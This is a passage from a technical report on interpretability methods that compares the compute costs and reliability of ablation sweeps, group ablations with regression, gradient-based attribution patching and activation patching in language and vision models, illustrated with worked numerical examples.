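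## How can a sweep over thousands of components be made affordable?

A sweep that tests components one at a time needs a separate run of the network for every combination of component, prompt and replacement value:

$$\text{forward passes}=\text{components}\times\text{prompts}\times\text{replacement draws}$$

Ablating 1,024 heads one at a time on 200 prompts takes 204,800 forward passes with a constant replacement such as the mean, plus 200 for the unedited network. Resample ablation with ten random donors per prompt takes just over two million.

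Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give a useful benchmark for speed. On one H100 graphics processor, they needed about 1.7 seconds to run 120 multiple-choice history questions through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with some of its heads ablated, or about 71 questions per second. At that speed, sweeps over the same model would take:

| Sweep over 200 prompts | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
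| 1,024 heads, constant replacement | 204,800 | 48 minutes |
| 1,024 heads, ten random donors | 2,048,000 | 8 hours |
| 458,752 MLP neurons, constant replacement | 91,750,400 | 15 days |

A single sweep over heads is therefore often practical without any shortcuts. It takes much more compute if the model has to generate its answers, because each new token takes another pass, or if every head needs its own control edits. Editing each token position separately takes even more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

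### Running several edits at once

A graphics processor handles many prompts together as a *batch*, and each row of the batch can receive a different edit. To ablate each of a layer's 32 heads separately, the program can make 33 copies of a prompt and attach one hook to the input of the output projection. The hook replaces head 1's block in row 1, head 2's block in row 2, and so on. Row 33 stays unedited as the baseline.

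Running many copies of a prompt in one batch, each with a different component edited, saves time because the processor reads the model's weights from memory once per batch, however many rows the batch contains. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, so if the experimenter's prompts already keep the processor fully busy, adding edited copies gains nothing.

Reusing the early layers does reduce the arithmetic. An edit in layer 20 can't change layers 1 to 19, so the program can save the residual stream from the unedited run and start again at layer 20. With $L$ layers and the same number of components in each, the average share of the network that still has to run is

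$$\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{L-\ell+1}{L}=\frac{L+1}{2L}$$

For 32 layers this is 51.6%, a reduction of nearly half. The two methods combine well because all the edits to one layer start from the same saved stream. Storing the stream at every layer for 200 prompts of 50 tokens takes about 2.6 gigabytes if the stream has 4,096 entries of two bytes each.

Edits made only at the last token take even less compute. In a language model of this kind, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the edit leaves every earlier position unchanged. The program can reuse their keys and values and recompute one position instead of 50.

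TransformerLens and NNsight support these methods directly. TransformerLens can start a forward pass at a chosen layer from a saved residual stream, and NNsight can combine several inputs, each with its own edit, in one batched run. Experimenters can also write the row-by-row hook themselves in either library, but should then check that a row's result doesn't depend on which other edits share its batch.

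### Ablating heads in random groups

Ablating many heads in the same run saves even more compute. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 heads mattered and the metric had no noise. Ablating half the heads would show which half contains it, and ten such halvings would find it. In practice, several heads matter and the metric is noisy, so researchers ablate overlapping random groups and use regression to work out which heads explain the results.

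Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, borrow their version from signal processing, where *compressed sensing* reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. For Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the procedure is as follows:

1. Build 100 *masks*, each a list of about 20 of the 1,024 heads. The masks are balanced, so every head appears in about two of them.
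2. For each mask, set the listed heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on 100 problems.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the heads that were off.
4. Rank the heads by their coefficients and select the five most negative.

The regression has 1,024 unknown coefficients but only 100 measurements, so ordinary least squares would have infinitely many solutions. Bair and colleagues use the *Lasso*, which adds a penalty on the total size of the coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. With $R$ masks, $y_i$ for the accuracy under mask $i$, and $\Phi_{ij}=1$ if mask $i$ ablates head $j$, it minimises

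$$\frac{1}{2R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\Phi_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|x_j|$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with nothing ablated, and $x_j$ is the estimated change from ablating head $j$.

The method assumes *sparsity*, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task, and *additivity*, meaning that the effect of ablating a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects. The regression treats any interaction between heads as noise. If both assumptions hold, the number of measurements needed grows roughly in proportion to $k\ln(N/k)$ for $k$ important heads among $N$. For 5 important heads among 1,024, this expression is about 27, but it must be multiplied by a constant that the theory does not determine.

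Additivity fails for what Bair and colleagues call *universal heads*. Ablating only head 29 of layer 1 (counting layers from zero) lowers accuracy on GSM8K from 78.5% to 1.2%, and ablating head 31 of the same layer does about as much damage. Any mask that includes one of these heads pushes accuracy close to zero, so the other heads in the mask can't lower it much further. Two such heads, each in two masks, spoil up to four of the 100 measurements. Bair and colleagues remove universal heads from their rankings and study them separately.

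### How well does the regression do?

Bair and colleagues compare their method with two exhaustive searches. A one-pass search ablates each of the 1,024 heads once and selects the five with the largest effects. A greedy search selects the head whose ablation does the most damage, keeps it ablated, and repeats the sweep until it has selected five heads, which takes 5,120 evaluations. An *evaluation* here is one run over the whole set of problems, not one forward pass.

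The next table gives the loss when all five selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B are switched off. For mathematics, code and rhyming, the loss is in percentage points of accuracy. For swearing, it is the percentage drop in the number of swear words the model produces when asked for them. The last column comes from a different part of the paper and is an average over three random seeds.

| Task | Greedy (5,120 evaluations) | One pass (1,024) | Balanced masks, single comparison | Balanced masks, average of three seeds |
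|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 evaluations) | 40.6 |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200) | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200) | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100) | 18.3 |

In the single comparison, balanced masks match the one-pass search on GSM8K with about a tenth of the compute and greatly outperform it on swearing. But on every task they did better in that comparison than in their three-seed average, and by the averages the one-pass search does better on three of the four tasks. More masks help, raising the average loss on GSM8K to 44.1 points with 200 evaluations and 52.4 with 300, which is more than the one-pass search achieves and close to the greedy result.

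The evaluation counts also appear to leave out tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads ablated, and keeping the settings whose selected heads do the most damage when ablated. If each of the nine combinations uses its own masks, that takes $3\times(100+200+300)=1{,}800$ evaluations, more than a one-pass sweep. Reusing settings from another task would avoid most of these evaluations, but the best settings differed between tasks and between models.

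The selected heads do seem to matter for mathematics. Ablating them lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points, compared with an average of 6.0 points for five random heads, while the average over four general tests fell by only about one point. Ablating the selected heads also had a large effect on a separate set of arithmetic problems, and mean ablation did nearly as much damage as zeroing (36.3 points).

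### The same damage from different heads

Editing a set of heads can damage the model as much as expected even if many of the heads are wrong. Bair and colleagues treated the top heads from the one-pass search as the correct answer and measured *recall*, the share of them that the masks also found. With 100 evaluations, recall for the top five was 0.33, so on average fewer than two of the five heads matched. It rose to 0.40 with 200 evaluations and 0.53 with 300. Guessing five heads at random would give about 0.005, so the method does much better than chance, but it doesn't reliably identify individual heads.

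Most of the damage comes from two heads, head 21 of layer 16 and head 13 of layer 15. Ablating both lowers accuracy on GSM8K by 35 points, so ablating any list of five heads that includes them will do a lot of damage, whatever the other three are. In the run that lost 48.4 points, they ranked fourth and first, respectively. Even the top two had a recall of only 0.5 with 100 evaluations, partly because a head that matters can rank slightly too low. Earlier work using a different method had found the same two heads in this model, attending to the two numbers in an arithmetic problem.

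The design also can't tell some heads apart. If each of 1,024 heads appears in two of 100 masks chosen at random, there are only 4,950 possible pairs of masks, so roughly one head in five will share both of its masks with another head. Those two heads are always on or off together, so no regression can separate their effects. In the smallest design that Bair and colleagues suggest, 100 masks with 1% of the heads in each, every head appears only once and each mask contains about ten heads that the data can't distinguish. The one-pass ranking used as the correct answer is also noisy, since 100 problems give accuracy only in steps of one percentage point.

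These lists are adequate for disabling a skill with a few edits. A paper that makes claims about individual heads should first ablate each one separately.

### Effects in a damaged network

A regression coefficient also has a different meaning from an effect in an ordinary sweep. Ordinary ablation removes a head from an intact network. In a group design, other heads are always missing too. If the program ablates each of the others independently with probability $p$, and $S$ is the set it happens to ablate, an unpenalised regression with enough data estimates

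$$\beta_a=\mathbb E_S\big[E_{S\cup\{a\}}-E_S\big]$$

This is the extra damage from losing head $a$, averaged over many partly damaged networks. (A positive value means damage here, so the sign is the reverse of $x_j$ in the Lasso.) For two heads that interact only with each other, it reduces to $\beta_a=E_a+p\,I_{ab}$. For the earlier pair of compensating heads, with single effects of 0.1 and an interaction of 1.3, the coefficient depends heavily on the share of heads ablated:

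| Share of heads ablated | Coefficient of each head |
|---|---|
| Only the head itself | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.75 |

A design that ablates 2% of the heads misses backup heads almost as badly as single ablation does. Ablating half of the heads detects backup heads easily, but it measures effects in a network that may barely work. Kramár and colleagues analyse a simpler estimator, the average result when a component is in the group minus the average when it is not. They also find that interactions bias it by an amount proportional to $p$. This bias is a problem when approximating single effects but useful for predicting the effects of larger edits.

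Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) had the second aim in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. Their method, COAR, ablates a random 5% or 10% of a network's components at a time and fits an ordinary linear regression for each input. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the components were 22,720 convolutional filters, small pattern detectors that slide over the image. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 group ablations, over four times as many as a complete sweep would need.

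Shah and colleagues then ablated new random groups of 5% of ResNet-50's filters. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results, against 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of ablating filters one at a time. In a vision transformer the gap was smaller (0.76 against 0.65). When they ablated 10% of ResNet-50's filters instead of the 5% used for fitting, the correlations fell to 0.48 and 0.10, so COAR's coefficients work best when the fraction of filters ablated matches the one used for fitting. COAR also beat the other methods with two to five times fewer ablations. Shah and colleagues used it to choose eight filters whose removal lowered accuracy on photographs of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while leaving overall accuracy about the same.

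ProxySPEX estimates interactions between components. Butler and colleagues tested 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each head ablated about half the time. They fitted *gradient boosted trees* to the results. Each tree splits the data by whether particular heads are on or off, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Because one branch can depend on several heads, the trees can represent interactions without listing every combination. The method then converts the trees into a sum of single-head and interaction terms, keeps the largest terms, and searches for the best set of heads to retain.

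This preserved more accuracy on 111 new questions than either a Lasso fit or the best of 5,000 randomly chosen subsets, for three groups of layers and several numbers of retained heads. Interactions, mostly between heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the fitted effects in the later layers. Butler and colleagues also scale up the remaining outputs to make up for the missing ones, doubling them when half a layer is off, so the results include the model's response to that rescaling.

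ProxySPEX is efficient for studying interactions but not for an ordinary sweep. At 1.7 seconds per subset, the 5,000 results took about 2.5 hours, whereas ablating the 96 heads one at a time would take under three minutes. Testing all 4,560 pairs exactly would take about as many evaluations as ProxySPEX used, but it would miss interactions among three or more heads. The trees work well when interactions among many components come with interactions among smaller groups of the same components. Butler and colleagues found this pattern for words and image patches in a model's input, and in their simulations the trees did worse without it.

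Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K and found similar losses, 41.9 points for ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations and 41.1 for balanced masks with 300. However, ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual budget but searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain both main mathematics heads, while the masks covered all 1,024 heads. The 41.1 is also well below the three-seed average of 52.4 the same paper gives for 300 evaluations, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

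### Estimating every effect from a gradient

*Attribution patching* avoids separate edits altogether. The *gradient* of the metric with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the metric changes when each entry of that activation changes slightly. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, computes the gradients for every component at once. With the report's sign convention, the first-order estimate of a component's effect on one prompt is

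$$E_c\approx(a_c-\tilde a_c)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}$$

where $a_c$ is the natural activation and $\tilde a_c$ the replacement. Suppose a head's output has just two entries, $(2.0,\,-1.0)$, the replacement is $(0.5,\,0)$ and the gradient is $(0.4,\,0.3)$. The edit would remove $(1.5,\,-1.0)$, so the estimated effect is $1.5\times0.4-1.0\times0.3=0.30$. If the metric is a logit difference, ablating the head should lower it by about 0.30.

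Neel Nanda proposed the name "attribution patching" in 2022 for the version that copies replacements from a run on another prompt. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. If the replacement is a precomputed mean, each prompt takes only one forward and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, 200 prompts with mean replacements take the equivalent of 600 forward passes, whether the estimates cover 1,024 heads or half a million neurons. An exact sweep over the heads alone takes 204,800 forward passes.

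The formula treats the network as linear between the natural activation and the replacement, so it should work best for small edits. Kramár and colleagues expect it to be more reliable for heads and neurons than for whole layers. It should also be less accurate for zero ablation than for mean ablation, since zeroing usually moves an activation further, though Kramár and colleagues did not test this.

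### Where the straight line fails

Gradient-based estimates can fail because of *saturation*. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a slight change in the attention scores hardly alters the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change could still shift the head's attention entirely to another token.

An attention head that attends to two tokens gives the first one the weight $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the first token's score minus the second's. If $z$ is 6, the weight is 0.998 and its slope is 0.0025. Suppose an edit to the head's query lowers $z$ to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12, but a linear estimate from the slope predicts a fall of $8\times0.0025=0.02$, which would make the component look about 45 times less important than it is.

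AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, fixes this by computing the attention weights exactly. It inserts the new query or key, recalculates the softmax, and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes. It applies to edits of queries and keys, which come before the softmax. Ablating a head's output doesn't require the correction for that head, because the edit comes after its softmax, but the attention of later heads may still saturate.

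The other failure is *cancellation*, which can occur when a component raises the metric directly but causes later components to lower it, as in self-repair. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the later response is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the later response by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

To reduce this problem, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that produces the response raises the estimate from 0.01 to 1.00 in one repetition. For a network with 32 layers, the average is about 0.04, which is still too small but much less likely to go unnoticed. The method takes up to 32 backward passes instead of one. Because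 it averages absolute values, the result also doesn't distinguish components that help from those that harm.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, measured the exact effects in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than measuring components in random order, in blocks or in random subsets. The attention correction recovered many of the queries and keys that attribution patching had missed. On single prompts, the repeated backward passes recovered a few important neurons, including two whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. They helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

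*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation in a more general way. It measures the gradient at several points between the natural activation and the replacement, and averages them:

$$E_c\approx(a_c-\tilde a_c)\cdot\frac1Z\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{a_c+t_k(\tilde a_c-a_c)}$$

Here the $t_k$ are $Z$ evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. In the attention example, the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps are 0.005, 0.026, 0.105, 0.240 and 0.178. Their average is 0.111, so the predicted fall is $8\times0.111=0.89$, compared with a true fall of 0.88.

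The variant in the formula changes the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so it needs about $Z\times L$ passes. Another variant needs only $Z$ passes because it moves along a line between the two prompts' input vectors and takes gradients for all components at each step. With five steps and 32 layers, this reduces the number of passes per prompt pair from 160 to five.

### Gradients against exact edits

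*MIB* compares gradient methods with exact edits, though it scores whole circuits and not the estimates for individual components. Each method ranks the connections of a network, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the top of each ranking. It then gives everything outside the circuit the activations from an altered prompt and checks how much of the full model's logit difference remains. The score is the average distance from a perfect match over all sizes, so 0 is best:

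| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Science questions (easy), Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edit of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
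| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

In GPT-2 small, the gradient methods do almost as well as exact edits. In Qwen they do far better, which is surprising because they only approximate what exact edits measure. *MIB* offers two explanations. Exact edits were so slow that the benchmark used fewer prompts for them, which makes the ranking noisier. Also, the effect of editing one connection, whether exact or approximated, may not predict what happens when thousands of connections change together. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but if the first is right, a fixed amount of compute may be better used to approximate effects on many prompts than to measure them exactly on a few.

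Integrated gradients was the best method overall in *MIB*, but plain attribution patching did better on the harder set of science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, scoring 0.18 against 0.22 and 0.37 for the two integrated versions (lower is better). Rankings of whole heads and MLP blocks scored much worse than rankings of connections. This is mainly because the benchmark counts every outgoing connection of an included component towards the circuit's size, so the poor scores don't mean that gradients estimate the importance of heads poorly.

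Other results are less favourable to gradient estimates. Shah and colleagues compared COAR with other methods, including a gradient estimate of the effect of zeroing each filter. For ResNet-50, predictions from this estimate had a correlation of 0.17 with the results of group ablations, half the correlation achieved using exact single effects. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based estimates varied more from prompt to prompt than exact effects did. An approximation that works for one architecture, edit and task still needs to be checked on others.

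### A cheap screen, then exact edits

These approximations are most useful as a screen for choosing which components to edit exactly. Kramár and colleagues recommend this two-stage design because the exact edits will reveal any components that the screen overrated, but nobody will edit the ones it underrated.

An exact sweep over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes less than an hour on short questions, so screening isn't worthwhile. For the same model's 458,752 neurons, the first stage could be attribution patching on 200 discovery prompts. This would take roughly ten seconds at the speed measured on the H100, although a backward pass needs more memory. Kramár and colleagues advise using a neuron's value after its nonlinear function, because the metric is closer to linear in that value.

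In the second stage, the experimenter ablates perhaps the top 2,000 neurons one at a time on 200 held-out prompts. That takes 400,000 forward passes, or about an hour and a half if early-layer computation isn't reused. The experimenter should fix the size of the shortlist in advance and use the same replacement value in both stages, since the ranking can depend on that value. The study should report the exact effects rather than the gradient estimates.

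Testing a random sample of the rejected components is also worthwhile because it can reveal a bad screen, though a sample of a few hundred can't show that the shortlist is complete. Suppose the experimenter ablates 500 random neurons from outside the shortlist and none has an important effect. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.6% of the rejected neurons are important, but that could still be around 2,700 of the 456,752.

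Testing the rejected components in random groups gives a stronger check for the same effort, since every run tests many components. Kramár and colleagues edit random subsets of the rejected components and compare the average result with and without each component. They then look for the smallest threshold $\theta$ at which a statistical test can rule out an effect of $\theta$ or more for every rejected component. This threshold is an upper limit on the largest effect that the screen missed.

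This limit again depends on rough additivity, and it applies to single effects. Two neurons that compensate for each other may not stand out in the gradient screen, the exact edits or the group check. A study that needs to find such pairs has to use some of its compute to test larger groups, or to run a second screen with the strongest components already ablated.

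## How does a sweep of ablations compare with activation patching?

Activation patching copies an activation from the network's run on one prompt, the donor, into its run on another and measures how the output changes. Resample ablation does this with a randomly chosen donor. In most patching experiments, the experimenter writes the donor prompt to differ from the other prompt in a single respect, and the choice of difference determines which components the experiment can find.

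### One patch, step by step

In the Mary and John task, let the *clean prompt* be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Its correct continuation is "John", as GPT-2 small predicts. Changing the second "Mary" to "John" gives a *corrupted prompt* whose answer is "Mary". The metric $m$ is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

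1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one.

The *normalised recovery* of component $c$ is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

$$R_c=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

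Suppose the metric is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one, and patching a head raises the corrupted value to −1.2. The recovery is then 1.8/6.0, or 0.30. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean value scores 1. Scores below 0 and above 1 also occur.

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called *denoising*. In *noising*, the experimenter copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how far the output moves toward the corrupted run's output.

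### Patching is usually a sweep too

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends a procedure that ends by repeating the patch for every activation of interest. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, also notes that researchers sweep over layers, token positions and prompt pairs.

The clean prompt has 14 tokens, counting one per word and one for the comma. Patching the residual stream at each position, at the start of each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, would take 168 runs. But the two prompts first differ at the tenth token, and the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position. The first nine positions therefore have the same activations in both runs, so patching them can't change anything. This leaves five positions to patch in each layer, or 60 runs.

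Recovery must be 1 at two locations, and any other value there means the code has a bug. Restoring the stream at the changed name before the first layer reproduces the clean run, because nothing else differs between the prompts. Restoring it at the last token after the final layer reproduces the clean prediction, because the network computes its prediction from that vector alone.

A sweep over heads takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, the same number as a sweep of ablations, plus one extra run to save the donor's activations. Heimersheim and Nanda list noising and resample ablation as a single technique, since the edit is the same whether or not the donor matches the current prompt. The size of the change does depend on the match. With $\delta$ and $\delta'$ for the varying parts of the component's output on the two prompts, and assuming that both kinds of prompt have the same mean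 output and total variance $V$, the mean squared size is

$$\mathbb E\|\delta'-\delta\|^2=2V-2\,\mathbb E[\delta'\cdot\delta]=2V(1-\rho),\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathbb E[\delta'\cdot\delta]}{V}$$

For a random donor, $\rho$ is zero and the change is $2V$, as in the earlier comparison of replacement values. For a donor that differs by one word, $\rho$ might be 0.9. The change would then be $0.2V$, a tenth of the size under resampling and a fifth of the size under mean ablation. A smaller change is less likely to produce an activation that the network would not normally have.

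### What each method can find

An ablation shows what the network loses without all the information a component carries, while a patch shows only whether the component carries the difference between two particular prompts. For example, the original prompt might be "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key to the cabinet". A head that signals that a verb is due has the same output in both runs, so copying that output from one run to the other has no effect, even if ablating the head does.

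Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that tell the two people apart, but not components that recognise a political leader or make the answer a country, because those are equally necessary for both prompts.

The choice of prompt pair also makes activation patching more precise than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with an Italian version to find where the model represents the language, and with "The Louvre is in" to find where it handles the landmark. Ablating a component would show an effect if the component mattered for either. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make "is" less likely in a sentence about a dog, even though the neuron has no general role in subject–verb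 agreement.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that ablation finds a broad set of components, many of them irrelevant, while activation patching with matched prompts finds a precise but incomplete set. This is a fair summary, but ablation can also be incomplete because it misses components that have backups.

Small changes to the corrupted prompt can trace quite different information. The examples below adapt a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the clean prompt above, with only the names shown:

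| Names in the corrupted prompt | Correct answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Mary | the recipient's name and its position |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | the recipient's name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | none | whether the giver's name appeared earlier |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | none | all of these together |

In the second row, the recipient is the second person mentioned in both prompts, so patching a head that tracks only this position transfers no new information.

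Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which names to change in the prompt can determine whether a sweep finds the name movers, the best-known heads in the task. They counted a head as detected if its recovery was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Patching detected only one of the three name movers when they replaced the giver's name at its second mention, but almost every variant of patching detected all three when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence.

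Activation patching also requires a pair of prompts, and a good pair is hard to write, whereas an ablation needs only ordinary prompts and a metric. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond, and they should differ in only one property. Mueller and colleagues note that this works best when the property has two values, such as singular and plural, and that it is less clear how to build pairs for a property with many values.

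Li and Janson compared component rankings from ablations using different replacement values with those from a noising patch, which used the same sentence with different names. On the Mary and John task, mean and resample ablation ranked components fairly similarly to the patch, while zero ablation agreed with it much less.

### Noising and denoising find different components

Heimersheim and Nanda use a circuit of three components to show why the direction of a patch matters. A and B both feed C, and only C feeds the output. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In an OR circuit, C is on if either A or B is on. In an AND circuit, C needs both. The results of patching A alone, or A and B together, are as follows:

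| Circuit | Noise A | Noise A and B | Denoise A | Denoise A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A OR B | no loss | behaviour lost | fully restored | fully restored |
| C = A AND B | behaviour lost | behaviour lost | nothing restored | fully restored |

In the OR circuit, noising A leaves B on, so C stays on and A looks irrelevant. Denoising A switches C on even though B is still off. In the AND circuit, noising A switches C off, but denoising A doesn't switch C on while B remains corrupted. A noising sweep would therefore miss A and B in the OR circuit, and a denoising sweep would miss them in the AND circuit.

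Like noising, an ordinary ablation sweep damages one component while the others keep working, so it can miss a component that has a backup. Denoising is therefore a useful second experiment when an ablation shows no effect and the experimenter suspects a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR circuits, though real backups fit this model only roughly. They cite the Hydra effect paper's estimate that later components compensate for about 70% of a lost contribution, which still leaves about 30% for a sweep to detect.

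Researchers often say that noising tests whether an activation is *necessary* and denoising tests whether it is *sufficient*. Both properties depend on the rest of the run. An activation is sufficient in this sense if patching in its clean value restores the answer while everything the patch doesn't affect stays corrupted.

Denoising a component late in the network can restore the answer even when earlier components do most of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation includes the head's contribution from the clean run. Denoising the head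 alone restores nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Noising either component breaks the behaviour. Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes, while noising finds more of the steps that lead there.

The distinction between noising and denoising partly disappears when both prompts are ordinary examples of the task. Copying activations from a sentence in which John gives the apple into one in which Mary gives it is noising if the Mary sentence counts as clean, and denoising if it counts as corrupted. If a dataset contains every pair in both orders, the two methods have the same average result. In the OR circuit that average would be 0.5, because patching A changes everything in one order and nothing in the other. An experimenter can avoid averaging away this difference by reporting results separately for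 each direction, for example plural into singular and singular into plural.

### A theorem about the disagreement

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives exactly what patching and ablation measure in a simplified network. The theorem concerns a choice between two answers, A and B, which the network makes according to the sign of a score:

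$$s(x)=s_0(x)+\sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

Each term of the sum comes from one *carrier*, a component that writes a fixed direction into the residual stream. The coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly the carrier writes on prompt $x$, and $\beta_i$ is how much that direction moves the score. $s_0$ contains everything else, including a constant. The theorem assumes that the carriers' outputs add up, that the score is a linear function of the stream, and that editing one carrier leaves $s_0$ and the other carriers unchanged, which rules out self-repair.

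Take a donor prompt $x_A$ with a positive score and a receiver prompt $x_B$ with a negative one. Patching carrier $i$ from the donor into the receiver and deleting it from the receiver change the receiver's score by

$$\text{patch: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A)-\alpha_i(x_B)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

The effect of a patch depends on how much the carrier's coefficient differs between the two prompts, while the effect of an ablation depends on the coefficient's level on the receiver prompt. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other. A carrier with the same large coefficient on both prompts has no effect when patched and a large effect when ablated. A carrier that is inactive on the receiver and active on the donor has a large effect when patched and none when ablated.

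Khemais constructs a case in which every single patch flips the answer and no single ablation does. With two carriers, it works out as follows. Let $s_0=0$ and $\beta_i=1$, and let each carrier have a coefficient of 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver:

| Run | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | A |
| Receiver | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | B |
| Receiver, carrier 1 patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
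| Receiver, carrier 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |

The same happens with carrier 2. Someone who only patched would conclude that each carrier controls the answer, while someone who only ablated would conclude that neither matters.

Khemais attributes the result to redundancy, but the way of counting also contributes. The ablation halves the score, from −1.0 to −0.5, which a logit difference would register and a count of flipped answers does not. The zero point matters too. If the experimenter replaces the coefficient with its average over the two prompts instead of deleting it, the score changes by

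$$\beta_i\left(\frac{\alpha_i(x_A)+\alpha_i(x_B)}{2}-\alpha_i(x_B)\right)=\frac12\,\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A)-\alpha_i(x_B)\big)$$

This is exactly half the effect of the patch, so in this model mean ablation on a balanced pair ranks the carriers in the same order as patching. The dissociation comes from deleting a component, not from ablation in general. This fits Li and Janson's finding that zero ablation agreed least with the patching benchmark.

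Khemais states the theorem for edits to weights, in which a direction is projected out of a component's output matrix. Unlike patching, which changes one run, such an edit changes every run. But for a single component on a given prompt, Khemais proves that the edit has the same result as removing that direction from the activation. In five small trained transformers, the two results differed by at most $7.7\times10^{-6}$ logits, which is rounding error. The theorem therefore also covers ordinary zero ablation within the simplified model.

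The trained networks looked up a value in a short list of key-value pairs, with a marker indicating whether the displayed symbol was the true key or a disguised version of it. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP block flipped the answer on 85% of test pairs, with a median recovery of 1.04. Removing the relevant directions from the block's weights still left 57% of answers correct. This supports the theorem, although the removal clearly had an effect, since it made the other 43% of answers wrong.

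Ablating a head breaks the assumption that carriers don't affect each other, because the MLP block in the same layer takes the head's output as input. Khemais compared the simplified model's predictions with the edited networks' answers for 39 sets of ablated components. The more the components interacted, the worse the predictions were (rank correlation −0.83). A threshold that had cleanly separated good predictions from bad ones on the first 14 sets failed on the other 25, and Khemais withdrew it. These networks are all tiny and trained on artificial tasks, so we don't know how often the two methods disagree this sharply in a language model.

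### How to corrupt the prompt

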